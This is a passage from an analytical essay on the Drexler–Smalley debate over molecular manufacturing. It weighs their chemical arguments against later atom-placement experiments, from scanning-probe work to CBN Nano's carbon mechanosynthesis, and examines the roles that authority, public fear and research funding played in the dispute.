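But Drexler went too far in telling KurzweilAI that Smalley's limits on molecular manufacturing "clearly do not apply". A lipase in a dry solvent is still an enzyme, and it makes esters, the family of compounds that includes fats and many scents. None of these experiments produced silicon crystals or steel. They also did not involve ribosomes, which depend on water to bring them transfer RNAs, and the cells that made the enzymes were full of water. Klibanov's work shows that Smalley was wrong about a point of chemistry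 he had stated confidently, but it offers little direct support for a factory without enzymes.

### Drexler's dry factory

In his answer to the dilemma, which Kurzweil dates to 3 September, Drexler chose the dry machine. His factories would contain "no enzymes, no living cells", so Smalley's questions about growing and feeding enzymes did not apply. For errors and breakdowns, which any factory has, Drexler proposed ordinary engineering methods, such as spare parts that take over from failed ones.

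Smalley complained that Drexler had "walked out of the room" where they had been discussing real chemistry. But Drexler had not contradicted himself. He could cite enzymes to show that precise chemistry is possible without fingers, and still propose machines that contain no enzymes. The comparison did lose some of its value, though, because an enzyme gets its precision from a pocket of many atoms shaped by evolution. A designer who gives up enzymes needs separate evidence that a simpler tool can be precise enough.

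The two men were also discussing different books. Smalley asked about "the nanobot assembler idea" in *Engines of Creation*, while Drexler answered with the factory in *Nanosystems*. Bensaude-Vincent (2004), in *Two Cultures of Nanotechnology?*, observes that Drexler and his opponents all drew on living systems and described them as machines, but viewed them very differently. In the letters, Drexler treated cells as proof that molecular machinery can work, but based his design on factories. Smalley treated the cell's chemistry as the only kind known to be precise enough.

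Drexler's case for dry precision rests on the theory of how reactions happen. Suppose a tool removes one hydrogen atom from a diamond surface. The hydrogen is bonded to a surface carbon atom at the start and to the tool at the end. The reaction coordinate measures progress between these two states, which here is roughly how far the hydrogen has moved from the carbon towards the tool. Partway along, the old bond has stretched, the new one has only begun to form, and the energy is at its highest. Chemists call this arrangement of atoms the transition state. It is the top of the pass in the energy landscape that Smalley had described in 1997, and its height above the starting point is the barrier. A side reaction crosses another pass and gives an unwanted product, as when the tool removes a neighbouring hydrogen instead.

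Transition-state theory estimates how often a pair of reactants gets over the barrier. In its simplest form the rate is

r = (kT/h) exp(−B/kT),

where B is the barrier, h is Planck's constant and kT, as before, is about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. The first factor is then about 6 trillion per second. Drexler argued that a machine could hold two molecules in the best alignment while their own vibrations knocked them together more than a trillion times a second.

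He claimed that well-chosen reactants would allow a million steps a second "with the reliability of digital switching operations in a computer". He gave no error rate in the letter, so this example assumes one failure in a trillion steps, each lasting a microsecond. For the right reaction to miss its deadline no more often than that, its barrier must be below about 0.32 electronvolts. For a side reaction to be equally rare, its barrier must be about 0.71 electronvolts higher than the right one's, a gap roughly a fifth of the strength of a carbon–carbon bond. Producing 99 good molecules for every bad one requires a gap of only 0.12 electronvolts. The speed is plausible for reactions with low barriers, but the reliability requires far more selectivity than most chemistry in a flask does.

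Drexler reasonably expected positional control to supply much of that selectivity by preventing reactants from meeting in the wrong places. If an arm has a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, heat shakes its tip by about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring hydrogens on a diamond surface are about 0.25 nanometres apart, so the tool would very rarely reach the wrong one.

Even a steady arm cannot prevent an unwanted reaction at the intended site. The tool might pull a carbon out of the surface along with the hydrogen, or the surface might rearrange itself. Drexler claimed only that positional control avoids "most" side reactions. Where a reaction still gave the wrong product, he wrote, the designer would have to change the reactants, their positions or the groups next to them, or give up that product.

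Drexler also used those neighbouring groups to answer the question about water. Chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site could reproduce some of the effects of a solvent or a catalyst. The graphene oxide experiment later gave a modest example, in which hydroxyl groups attached to a sheet partly substituted for water. Drexler's answer also brings the two positions closer than either man admitted. Smalley thought the reaction needed many atoms arranged around it, and Drexler was willing to put some there. They still disagreed about how many a tool would need and whether it could work without a liquid.

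Smalley had asked about chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler replied that chemists already make metals, semiconductors, diamond and nanotubes, either in solution or by chemical vapour deposition, in which a solid grows from a reactive gas. Smalley researched nanotubes, so he knew that precise structures can form without water. But vapour deposition coats a whole surface at once. Nobody in 2003 had a dry chemistry that could build a complicated object to a plan, one site at a time, and Smalley was right to ask for one.

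Drexler suggested starting in solution rather than with a dry factory. Self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves in a liquid, would produce simple molecular machines with limited positional control, and engineers would use those to build better ones. If this worked, Smalley's dilemma would no longer be a strong objection, because early machines could rely on wet chemistry and later ones on dry. The doubtful step is the transition, in which a machine that works in liquid has to make the first parts of one that works in a vacuum. Drexler did not explain that step in the letter, and Smalley did not ask about it in his final reply.

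### "A very, very short list"

In his last letter Smalley agreed that a robot arm could make two molecules react, but wrote that "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He gave two reasons.

One of Smalley's objections was that an arm moves in too few ways to guide a reaction. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid tool, while describing the positions of fifteen atoms takes 45, three for each atom. Smalley argued that the reactants must follow a particular reaction coordinate through this "many-dimensional hyperspace", and that simple mechanical motion could not guide them along it.

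This repeats Smalley's earlier demand for total control in more technical language, and it fails for the same reason. Nobody has to control all 45 numbers, because atoms in a well-chosen reaction follow the slope of the energy landscape, as a marble follows the bends of a curved gutter.

In the KurzweilAI report, Merkle offered his carbon-placing tool as a counterexample. If his calculations are right, the carbon meets no energy barrier on its way into the diamond surface, and the arm needs only two of its six kinds of motion.

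Smalley's other reason was stronger. Drexler had said that designers would choose conditions and products that worked. Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of these would be "anything but a very, very short list". This was a fair description of the published work in 2003. Kurzweil accused him of ignoring an extensive literature and supplied a bibliography, but most of its papers on particular reactions deal with removing hydrogen from a diamond or silicon surface or adding one or two carbon atoms to diamond, and many are calculations.

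Still, the lack of an argument for a long list doesn't show that the list is short, and even a short list might be enough. A ribosome makes every protein in the body by repeating one bond-forming reaction with about twenty amino acids. Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group sympathetic to Drexler, made a similar argument in a later discussion. He expected an efficient system to make only a few materials and compared its basic operations to the transistors in a microprocessor.

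A critic replied to him in Soft Machines' *Quotations for the week* that the bonds in a material, unlike the transistors in a microprocessor, are not all the same. Even in pure carbon, an atom at the edge of a surface has different neighbours from one in the middle, so a step that works in one place may fail in the other. Engineers would have to optimise a "rapidly proliferating babel of different operations". A machine building a solid block would face this difficulty at every edge and corner, whereas the ribosome avoids it by always adding to the end of a chain.

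The best version of Smalley's objection, which he did not spell out, is that only a few of the necessary reactions may work. That could make mechanosynthesis impractical for all but the simplest shapes, although a designer might choose shapes that can be built by repeating those few reactions. Neither Smalley nor Drexler estimated how many reactions a useful machine would need or how many were likely to work. Smalley nevertheless concluded that an assembler "cannot be built", which does not follow from a short list of workable reactions.

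The philosopher Bueno, in *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology*, considers the two sides incommensurable, meaning that they lacked common standards for settling the dispute. He traces this to their different goals, methods and theories, with Drexler arguing about mechanical feasibility and Smalley about chemical control. That describes the tone of the letters well, but both men accepted the same account of barriers and reaction paths, and both could have recognised a reaction that worked. Calculation and experiment could determine the length of the list.

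### Who owed a demonstration

Supporters and critics disagreed about which side had to prove its case. William Atkinson, who wrote a sceptical book on nanotechnology, debated this with Phoenix in letters. According to Nanotechnology Now, his main points included that the burden of proof lay on the assembler's proponents and that calculations alone could not show it to be possible. Phoenix had concluded for his organisation, in KurzweilAI's *CRN analyzes Drexler-Smalley debate* (2003), that Smalley had "failed to show why MNT [molecular nanotechnology] cannot work".

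These two judgements are compatible. Drexler claimed that the machines were feasible and Smalley claimed that they were impossible, so each needed evidence for his claim. If neither had enough, the reasonable conclusion was that nobody yet knew. If Smalley had said only that Drexler's case was unproven, he could have defended that position with the short list alone.

Drexler compared his studies to work on spaceflight before Sputnik and to calculations of nuclear chain reactions before the Manhattan Project. The comparison is fair in that theory can show a machine is possible before anyone builds it, but only if the theory covers the steps in doubt. *Nanosystems* set out general limits on speed and error, while the doubt was about hundreds or thousands of particular reactions. Drexler wrote that its analysis had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny", which is weaker evidence because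 so few experimenters had tried to test it.

In both of his letters in the magazine, Drexler called for an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing. Smalley responded to neither request.

Smalley wrote that Drexler's failure to provide "a working strategy" indicated that he "implicitly" agreed the idea could not work, even while Drexler explicitly denied this. This is a bad inference. People often believe that a problem has a solution before they can produce one, and Drexler had just outlined his strategy and named the book with the details. Smalley was entitled to find both inadequate, but by the same reasoning, his own failure to show that every design must fail would mean he implicitly agreed that some design could succeed.

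Seventeen years after *Engines of Creation*, Drexler still could not list the reactions that an assembler would use to copy itself. That was a good reason to think the problem was very hard, and perhaps to doubt that anyone would solve it soon, but Smalley drew a stronger conclusion.

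## What experiments have shown about placing atoms and molecules mechanically

Smalley called the two finger problems fundamental, so they should defeat any tool that tries to make a chosen bond and then let go. Experimenters can test this with a scanning-probe microscope, which has a single fine tip that can image individual atoms and molecules and sometimes move them, though very slowly. One type, the scanning tunnelling microscope, measures a tiny electric current between the tip and the surface. Another, the atomic force microscope, measures the force between them.

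### Moving single atoms and molecules

Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho, at Cornell University, used such an arm for chemistry in 1999, almost two years before Smalley's *Scientific American* article. They scattered iron atoms and carbon monoxide molecules on a silver surface at 13 kelvin (13 degrees above absolute zero). With the tip of a tunnelling microscope, they picked up a carbon monoxide molecule, carried it to an iron atom and bonded the two. They then added a second carbon monoxide molecule to the same iron atom. *Physics Today* reported that Lee and Ho identified the products by measuring how each molecule vibrated. According to the Cornell Chronicle's *CU physicists probe secrets of chemical bonding, a molecule at a time* (1999), they also found by luck that a carbon monoxide molecule on the tip sharpened the image enough to show the silver atoms, which let them see where each product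 sat on the surface.

Lee and Ho used one tip to do work that Smalley thought would need five to fifteen fingers, and the tip released what it carried. But they used voltage as well as position to move the molecules on and off the tip, and carbon monoxide readily attaches to iron. Their experiment refutes the finger problems as universal claims, without showing that placement alone can drive harder reactions.

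Oyabu, Custance and colleagues (2003), in *Mechanical Vertical Manipulation of Selected Single Atoms by Soft Nanoindentation*, moved single atoms without using a voltage. They cooled a silicon crystal to 78 kelvin and pressed the tip of an atomic force microscope gently towards one chosen atom. Repulsion from the last atom of the tip dislodged the chosen atom and left its neighbours in place. The team could also fill the gap with a silicon atom. Silicon crystals are held together by strong covalent bonds, so this was closer to the chemistry Drexler had in mind. The paper appeared in May 2003, seven months before the letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*.

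By 2008 members of the same Japanese group could work at room temperature. In *Complex Patterning by Vertical Interchange Atom Manipulation Using Atomic Force Microscopy*, Yoshiaki Sugimoto, Abe, Morita and colleagues (2008) lowered a tip carrying silicon atoms onto a surface that contained tin. The last atom of the tip swapped places with the tin atom below it, and the team repeated the swap to write the symbol "Si" in silicon atoms. NIMS (2008), a Japanese materials institute, explained that the two atoms briefly form a pair that belongs to both the tip and the surface. The pair's mechanical properties control the swap.

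The method depends on stickiness, since the tip must bond to the surface atom for the exchange to happen. It is still a long way from an assembler, because it only replaces atoms in the top layer of an existing crystal and doesn't build on top of it.

A later experiment measured the force needed to break a chemical bond with a microscope tip. AZoLifeSciences' *Researchers record the breaking of a single chemical bond using advanced microscopy* (2021) reports that a copper tip broke an iron–carbon bond with an attractive force of 150 piconewtons (trillionths of a newton), while a tip ending in a carbon monoxide molecule broke it with a repulsive force of 220 piconewtons. A designer can partly control stickiness by choosing what goes on the end of the tool, whereas Smalley treated it as a property of atoms in general.

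### A synthetic machine modelled on the ribosome

The chemist David Leigh and his team worked in liquid, without a microscope tip. Their paper *Sequence-specific peptide synthesis by an artificial small-molecule machine* (Lewandowski, De Bo and colleagues, 2013) describes a ring-shaped molecule that slides along a molecular strand. Amino acids attached to the strand block its path. A sulphur group on the ring takes the first amino acid off the strand and passes it to the end of a short chain that the ring carries. This restores the sulphur group and clears the way to the next amino acid. After the last one, the ring slips off the strand with the finished chain.

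The sulphur group can reach only the nearest amino acid, so the order on the strand determines the order in the product. The machine therefore selects between similar reactants by position, without a finger for each atom, and it releases every amino acid it picks up. Both facts are evidence against Smalley's original argument, but not against his later one about enzymes and water, because this machine works in a liquid and makes a short piece of protein.

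Leigh's machine is also extremely slow. In a university statement reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Artificial molecular machine synthesizes a small peptide*, Leigh said it needed 12 hours to add each building block and had linked only four. A ribosome is about 860,000 times as fast. The machine also removes the building blocks from its strand as it goes, so each machine can make only one molecule.

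Leigh's laboratory made up for this by running about 10¹⁸ machines at once. Smalley's imaginary nanobots reached almost the same number after 60 doublings, but Leigh's chemists made their machines by ordinary synthesis, without self-replication. If each machine makes one chain of six amino acids, together they produce about a milligram. Chemists can evidently make simple molecular machines in huge numbers, though nobody knows how to do the same for a machine of a billion atoms.

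### The CBN experiments

The work closest to Drexler's proposal comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing in three dimensions. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company fund it, and Freitas and Merkle have co-authored its papers. The company has filed patents and keeps the underlying data private. Its 2025 and 2026 papers are preprints, and no outside laboratory appears to have repeated the results.

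Experimenters rarely know how the atoms at the end of an ordinary microscope tip are arranged. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025), Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues reversed the usual roles of tip and surface. They replaced the sharp tip with a silicon probe that ends in a flat crystal face, and scattered tall molecules on the surface opposite. Each molecule acts as a tip of known structure that can both image the flat face and react with it.

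The molecule is a small rigid cage, mostly carbon, with three legs that attach to silicon. A pair of carbon atoms sticks up from the top, capped by a protective iodine atom. A voltage removes the iodine and exposes a very reactive end. The operators then set the voltage to zero, bring the chosen spot on the silicon face towards the molecule, pull the face back and make a new image. If nothing has changed, they try again, moving 50 trillionths of a metre closer each time.

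In the first experiments, the tool removed single hydrogen atoms from the silicon face. The team calculated that at one separation between the tool and the silicon, an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts keeps the hydrogen on the silicon, and that the barrier vanishes as they move closer together. At 4.4 kelvin, the thermal energy kT is less than a thousandth of an electronvolt, so heat could not carry the atom over such a barrier. The motion of the arm removes the barrier, which is how Drexler said positional control could drive a reaction.

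Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same kind of tool to add atoms. They used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms from a hydrogen-covered silicon surface, and the tool then placed its pair of carbon atoms across the gap. By adding a second pair to the first, the team made a chain of four carbons, a structure nobody had reported on silicon before. The team's largest pattern was an X of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms.

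Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the tool on bare silicon, where it often pulled out a silicon atom instead of leaving its pair of carbon atoms. They then made a version with shorter legs and carbon in place of the cage's one germanium atom. This strengthened the tool's bond to the carbon pair, and the new tool removed a silicon atom every time.

| Operation | Temperature | Successes |
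|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 4.4 K | 27 of 28 |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 4 K | 184 of 197 |
| Place a second pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 |
| Extend one pair to four carbons | 4 K | 45 of 49 |
| Extend the other pair to four carbons | 4 K | 27 of 32 |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 |
| Remove a silicon atom with the new tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 |
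| Remove a silicon atom with the new tool | 77 K | 100 of 100 |

All of these operations use a single tool, which releases the carbon it places. If the company's results are right, they contradict both of Smalley's objections ("fat fingers" and "sticky fingers") for covalent bonds, in reactions that happen while no voltage is applied.

Smalley predicted in his last letter that an arm would usually produce an unwanted reaction. The result on bare silicon partly supports him, since unwanted reactions occurred almost half the time. But the company then raised the success rate using methods Drexler had suggested in his reply, changing the groups beside the reaction site in one case and the tool in the other.

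Bond strengths alone were a poor guide to whether a tool would release the atoms it carried. The carbon pair moved from the tool to the silicon 93 per cent of the time, even though Cowie and colleagues estimated that its bond to the tool is slightly stronger than its first bond to the silicon (5.20 electronvolts against 5.14). Once released, the pair can form a second bond to the silicon, which makes the final arrangement more stable. A designer therefore has to work out the whole path of a reaction, as Smalley insisted, although the tool doesn't have to hold every atom along the way.

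These success rates are high for single reactions but far too low for a factory. Multiplying the rates for the four carbon steps gives about a 70 per cent chance of completing an eight-carbon pattern without a mistake. At 93 per cent a step, a hundred-step sequence would succeed about once in a thousand tries. Even 163 successes out of 163 are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2 per cent, whereas Drexler wanted the reliability of a digital computer. Error correction would help, and Blue and colleagues removed one stray silicon atom with the same technique, but a person had to find it first.

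The papers do not report how fast the method works. Each attempt ends with a new scan, which usually takes minutes on such an instrument. At one carbon pair a minute, a machine of a billion carbon atoms would take about 950 years to build. Chemists also have to make the tools in a flask, and each tool can deliver only one load. The company identifies its products mainly by comparing images with simulations, and Blue and colleagues acknowledge that the images cannot show exactly what kind of bonds the carbon has formed. Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) fairly describes the carbon work as a step towards a molecular assembler, but still short of one.

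### Criticisms that Smalley did not make

In 2004 Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield who wrote *Soft Machines*, gave a better reason than the finger problems to doubt Drexler's machines. He argued in *The future of nanotechnology* that Drexler's designs ignore how differently matter behaves at the nanoscale. Heat keeps every small part in random motion. Surfaces attract each other strongly for their size, so moving parts tend to stick together. In water, drag overwhelms momentum, so a part stops almost as soon as the push on it ends. Cells have machinery that exploits these conditions, and Jones proposed borrowing its components or its design methods.

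A dry factory in a vacuum would avoid drag, but heat and sticking would still be problems. The CBN experiments avoid most of the heat problem because at 4 kelvin, an arm's tip shakes only about a tenth as much as at room temperature. Sugimoto's exchange of atoms shows that heat does not always prevent accurate placement, but a factory would also need gears and bearings that keep fitting together while every part vibrates.

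Jones later set out his objections as research questions in Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*. The first was whether small rigid parts would keep their shape. Atoms at the surface of a crystal have fewer neighbours than those inside, so they often shift and bond to one another, which physicists call surface reconstruction. In a very small gear, a large share of the atoms are at the surface, so the gear might rearrange into a structure its designer did not intend. Parts of a small diamond component might even turn into graphite.

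Drexler's supporters replied to a later article by Jones in a letter, which the Foresight Institute published in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*. They called his points "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". They wrote that most diamond particles of this size do not turn into graphite if other atoms cap their surface bonds properly. They also said that gears would run in sealed housings that keep out stray molecules, and that rigid motors, unlike biological ones, would not need random thermal motion.

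The answer about capping works for a finished part, but a machine still building the part must uncap each site before adding to it, and the surface might rearrange itself at that moment. The CBN results offer some support to both sides. On bare silicon, the atoms around a single gap flickered between several arrangements even at 4 kelvin, and when Blue and colleagues made two gaps close together, the nearby atoms sometimes paired up in a new position. On the hydrogen-capped surface, Cowie and colleagues believe the tool pulled out a silicon atom only once in 351 attempts.

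Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who moves atoms with scanning probes, raised the same problem in a 56-page correspondence with Chris Phoenix, which Soft Machines made available. A computer can easily store the design of any molecule, but an assembler would also need a basic procedure for building it. One example from Soft Machines is to uncap a point on a surface, fetch a building block, carry it to the point, bond it there and restore the cap if necessary. Much of the correspondence was about which such procedures surface physics allows.

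Jones concluded from such limits that manufacturers would end up choosing materials to suit the process instead of the product's purpose. In Foresight Institute's *MNT-Soft Machines debate continues*, Christine Peterson agreed that the earliest systems would be very constrained but replied that later ones need not be. That is possible, but it assumes chemists will find many more workable reactions, which is the point in dispute.

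Moriarty, an experimenter, was fairer to both sides than Smalley and Drexler had been to each other. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes him as saying that Drexler made a "careful and clever choice" of system in *Nanosystems* that took the main surface problems into account. But he could not see why anyone thought the approach would extend to practically every element. He also said that Smalley had misunderstood key aspects of the proposal but had made other important criticisms. So he doubted Drexler's larger claims but did not think Smalley had refuted the basic idea.

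Freitas and Merkle's Nanofactory Collaboration added the concerns of the critics Moriarty and Jones to its list of unsolved technical problems, which it calls "lengthy but almost certainly incomplete".

Moriarty then won a British research grant in 2008 to test the proposals by attempting mechanosynthesis on diamond. His group did not build diamond, and its clearest result came from silicon. Atoms on one silicon surface sit in tilted pairs, like seesaws, and the group flipped chosen pairs with a force microscope at about 5 kelvin, using only the force of a chemical bond between the tip and an atom. Whether a pair flipped depended on its surroundings, including defects some distance away. The group also studied how the unknown structure at the end of a tip changes the results, and worked out the orientation of a single buckminsterfullerene molecule on a tip.

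This confirmed that mechanical force can control a single covalent bond. But it gave a practical reason to expect trouble with larger structures, since the same movement may have different effects in different places.

### What exists in late 2026

The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review that Congress required, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency of molecular manufacturing systems. It recommended funding researchers who could link their models to experimental demonstrations.

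Twenty years later there is still no general-purpose assembler, and no device that builds a copy of itself by positional control. Some product names could suggest otherwise. The "Matter Compiler" that Atomic Machines announced in October 2026 makes devices with details as small as a few microns, according to The Vanguard USA's *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a fast relay*, and a micron is thousands of atoms across. *ATLANT 3D Scales Atomic-Level Additive Manufacturing for Chips and AI* describes a "Nanofabricator" that deposits extremely thin layers of material in chosen places, which makes it closer to chipmaking equipment than to an assembler.

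Smalley's argument was wrong because a tool does not need a finger for every atom and can release what it carries. Lee and Ho had shown both points for one reaction before he published the argument in *Scientific American*. Later experiments extended the result to covalent bonds in silicon and, if CBN's papers are correct, carbon.

Smalley's claim that assemblers are impossible is unproven, but no experiment has refuted it. Every success with a mechanical arm has involved only a few reactions on carefully prepared surfaces, mostly at very low temperatures. Nobody has shown that enough reactions will work to build a complicated solid, or that small rigid machine parts will run reliably. Either problem could make a general assembler impossible, or just too difficult to be worth building. According to the Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, Jones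 considers Drexler's rigid machines feasible at least in theory, but not a practical path. In a 2014 conversation with Open Philanthropy, he was more hopeful about softer approaches, such as building with DNA.

Drexler was right that positional control could make chosen bonds, but his larger expectations have so far not been met. He wrote of a million operations a second and of factories that could make other factories. Forty years after *Engines of Creation*, the largest carbon pattern in CBN's papers contains 18 atoms, and its makers had to supply a fresh molecular tool for every two atoms. The slow progress is some evidence that the task is harder than he thought, but it would be stronger evidence if many laboratories had tried. According to Foresight's account of Jones's views, researchers had done little work on these questions since 2008.

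## Authority, public fear and funding as reasons to believe or doubt

Few readers of *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003 could check whether a mechanical arm can make a chosen chemical bond, but they could easily see that Smalley had a Nobel Prize and was worried about schoolchildren, and that Drexler led an institute devoted to his own idea. Both men wrote about public fear and its consequences, which probably persuaded more people than transition-state theory did. Some of this is evidence about whether assemblers are possible, but much of it bears on other questions, such as what the government should fund or what adults should tell children.

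### Smalley as teacher

Smalley never mentioned his Nobel Prize in the letters. Baum mentioned it in the introduction, and Foresight Institute's *Smalley/Drexler debate MNT in C&E News cover story* opened with "Nobel Winner Smalley Responds to Drexler's Challenge". The prize also helped Drexler's supporters, because an answer from a laureate made Drexler look important.

Drexler addressed his opponent as "Prof. Smalley", while Smalley wrote "Dear Eric" and signed himself "Rick". This seemed friendly in Smalley's first letter, where he apologises for any offence and thanks Drexler for getting him interested in the field. In his second letter he writes like a disappointed teacher. He says he asked about enzymes so that Drexler would realise the limits of his own approach, and adds, "For a moment I thought we were making progress." Later he writes, "But, no, you don't get it." In *Clash of the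 Nanotech Titans* (2003), the nanotechnology journalist Howard Lovy compared Smalley to a professor scolding a student.

Smalley knew far more than Drexler about how reactions go wrong in practice, so it was reasonable for him to correct Drexler. But he was as confident in his false claim that enzymes work only in water as he was in his reasonable worry that most reactions forced by a robot arm would give the wrong product. Readers could not tell from his tone which claim was more credible.

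Smalley's comparison of chemistry with love has a similar drawback. He wrote that pushing a boy and a girl together does not make them fall in love, and that "Chemistry, like love, is more subtle than that." An analogy is good evidence only if the two cases are alike in the way that matters, and whether these two were alike was the point in dispute. Chemists often find pairs of molecules that react as intended almost every time, whereas matchmakers cannot pair people that reliably, so the comparison is apt only for badly chosen reactants.

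### The schoolchildren

Smalley ended his last letter to Drexler by describing a talk he had given a few weeks earlier, "Be a Scientist, Save the World", to some 700 pupils from Houston-area schools. Hundreds of them had written essays on "Why I Am a Nanogeek" before his visit, and Smalley read the top 30. He reported that nearly half assumed self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried about what would happen as nanobots spread around the world. He told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

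This is weaker evidence than the figure of 700 suggests. Nearly half of 30 is about 14 essays, from a group already picked as the best of hundreds. Smalley also couldn't know where each child's fear came from. Baum's introduction names two other likely sources, Bill Joy's essay in *Wired* and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), a thriller about a swarm of nanobots. But Drexler had introduced the grey goo scenario and written about threats to life on Earth, so the charge had some basis.

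Even an accurate survey showing that children are frightened of assemblers would not be evidence about whether assemblers are chemically possible. If they are impossible, adults should reassure the children, who otherwise have some reason to worry.

The story does help explain why Smalley cared so much. He hoped nanotechnology would inspire young Americans to take up science "unlike any event since Sputnik", as he wrote for the government's report on its social implications, in a passage the Foresight Institute reprinted. Children who associated nanotechnology with killer robots were less likely to be inspired. In the same passage he wrote, "Let's turn on the lights and talk about it." He used the image again in 2003, when he asked "others in the chemical community" to join him in "turning on the light" for children. He was now asking chemists as a group to side with him against someone from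 outside their profession.

The New Atlantis, in a 2004 article sympathetic to Drexler, complained that Smalley had stopped using scientific reasoning and "resorted to an emotional appeal". This is a little unfair, because most of his last letter is about chemistry and he mentions children only in the final two paragraphs. But he did choose to end a technical argument with an accusation that chemistry could not test.

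### Drexler's borrowed authority

In his open letter to Smalley, Drexler relied partly on his claim to have introduced the term "nanotechnology" in the mid-1980s. Taniguchi had used it in 1974, but even if Drexler had been first, that would have entitled him only to say what he meant by the word. It would not have shown that anyone could build the machines.

Drexler also invoked a Nobel laureate, Richard Feynman. In his second letter, he traced molecular manufacturing to Feynman's 1959 talk "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", in which Feynman imagined factories building smaller factories, and he invited Smalley to help achieve Feynman's "grand vision". Toumey (2005), in *Apostolic Succession*, investigated the talk's influence and found only seven citations of it in scientific journals during the 1960s and 1970s. Toumey also wrote to scientists who had invented the main scanning-probe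 microscopes or first used one to position single atoms. The four who replied said that Feynman had not influenced the work. Drexler told Toumey that he came across a mention of the talk while looking for references for his own 1981 paper, so it does not seem to have given him the idea either.

Feynman's opinion is still some evidence, because he was a great physicist who saw no law of physics against arranging atoms one at a time. But it is evidence from authority, as Smalley's Nobel Prize is. Feynman was sketching possibilities in a talk and had not worked out the reactions an assembler would need. A reader who gives his opinion great weight on this subject has little reason to ignore Smalley's.

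Toumey also writes that Smalley once admired Drexler. According to a book by Ed Regis, Smalley used to call himself "a fan of Eric" and gave copies of Drexler's books to influential people at Rice. Toumey goes too far in suggesting that *Engines of Creation* eventually led to Smalley's Nobel Prize. The prize was for work done in 1985, and Smalley first read the book in 1991.

Drexler's other main appeal was to national security. He argued that the United States and its allies had to research molecular manufacturing because it could be abused, and that failing to develop it in a competitive world would be "equivalent to unilateral disarmament". The phrase recalls Cold War arguments about nuclear weapons. The comparison holds only if molecular manufacturing is possible, which Smalley denied.

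The appeal works better as an argument for finding out whether a technology is possible. Lovy quotes a report that Drexler wrote for the Royal Society, in which he imagined someone in 1940 rejecting measurements on uranium because they could not believe in a bomb a million times as powerful as ordinary explosives. Drexler wrote that the size of the expected consequences was a reason for "careful evaluation of feasibility, not for emotional dismissals". This is sound, because even a small chance that a sufficiently powerful technology can exist justifies paying for a study, although the possible consequences don't make that chance any larger.

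Baum also reports that Drexler considered the development of assemblers inevitable. Mody (2004), in *Small, but Determined*, argues that nanotechnology inherited from its futurist roots unusual forms of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt. Drexler's belief is hard to reconcile with his complaint that the "dangerous illusion" of infeasibility had impeded American progress, unless he expected another country to develop assemblers. The belief also presupposes that assemblers are possible.

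### Protecting the money

Smalley and Drexler both wanted the government to support nanotechnology, but they disagreed about what would endanger that support. Baum wrote that Smalley thought speculation about the technology's dangers threatened government support. Drexler predicted that "false claims of impossibility" would fail to calm the public and leave other researchers facing "a destructive backlash". Kurzweil also thought that denying both the promise and the peril would backfire.

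The Foresight Institute wrote that Smalley had tried to dismiss Joy's concerns because he feared for government funding. The timing gives this some support, since his language hardened after Joy's essay. But he was already talking about fat and sticky fingers in 1997, before there was a National Nanotechnology Initiative to defend, so he did not invent the objection in response to Joy. By 2001 he had taken it further, dropping his earlier concession about assemblers working above one nanometre. Worry about funding may explain this, but he may also have changed his mind or needed to keep an article for the public short.

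Drexler was not a neutral judge of whether assemblers were feasible either, because his reputation and his institute depended on people taking them seriously.

The dispute extended to Congress, where one version of the nanotechnology bill required a study of the technical merits of molecular manufacturing and, if possible, a timeline and research agenda. According to The New Atlantis, the final version required only a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible, which chemists had already shown. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, admitted to a reporter that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to have the original study removed. The group's president, F. Mark Modzelewski, nevertheless ridiculed the idea that "some devious cabal" was responsible. He also compared the writings of Glenn Reynolds, a law professor allied with Drexler, to a drunk's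 claims that bugs were crawling under his skin.

Congress passed the bill before the letters appeared in print, so the exchange cannot have caused the change. Smalley's earlier statements may have made the change easier, because they let officials treat the study as a waste of money. Lovy thought government and business had accepted Smalley's dismissal of Drexler mainly because it was convenient, but he also wrote that he was not qualified to judge whose science was better.

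The New Atlantis argues that politicians had actually paid for Drexler's vision. It quotes Representative Michael Burgess, who told the House that the country was moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". A few speeches are weak evidence for why Congress voted as it did, but they suggest that Drexler's ideas could help win funding for nanotechnology as well as threaten it.

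A later, undated article in The New Atlantis reports that none of the federal research money had so far gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even to the basic experiments that the National Research Council called for in 2006. If officials refuse to fund experiments because a Nobel laureate has called the goal impossible, the lack of progress is not independent evidence that he was right.

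### How observers judged the exchange

People close to chemistry tended to disagree with people close to Drexler about who won the debate. The mailing-list post *Wired article on Drexler* quotes a Georgia Tech graduate student who remembered everyone in his research group reading the letters. He wrote that their "general consensus" was that Smalley had "cleaned Drexler's clock". Kurzweil thought Drexler had won.

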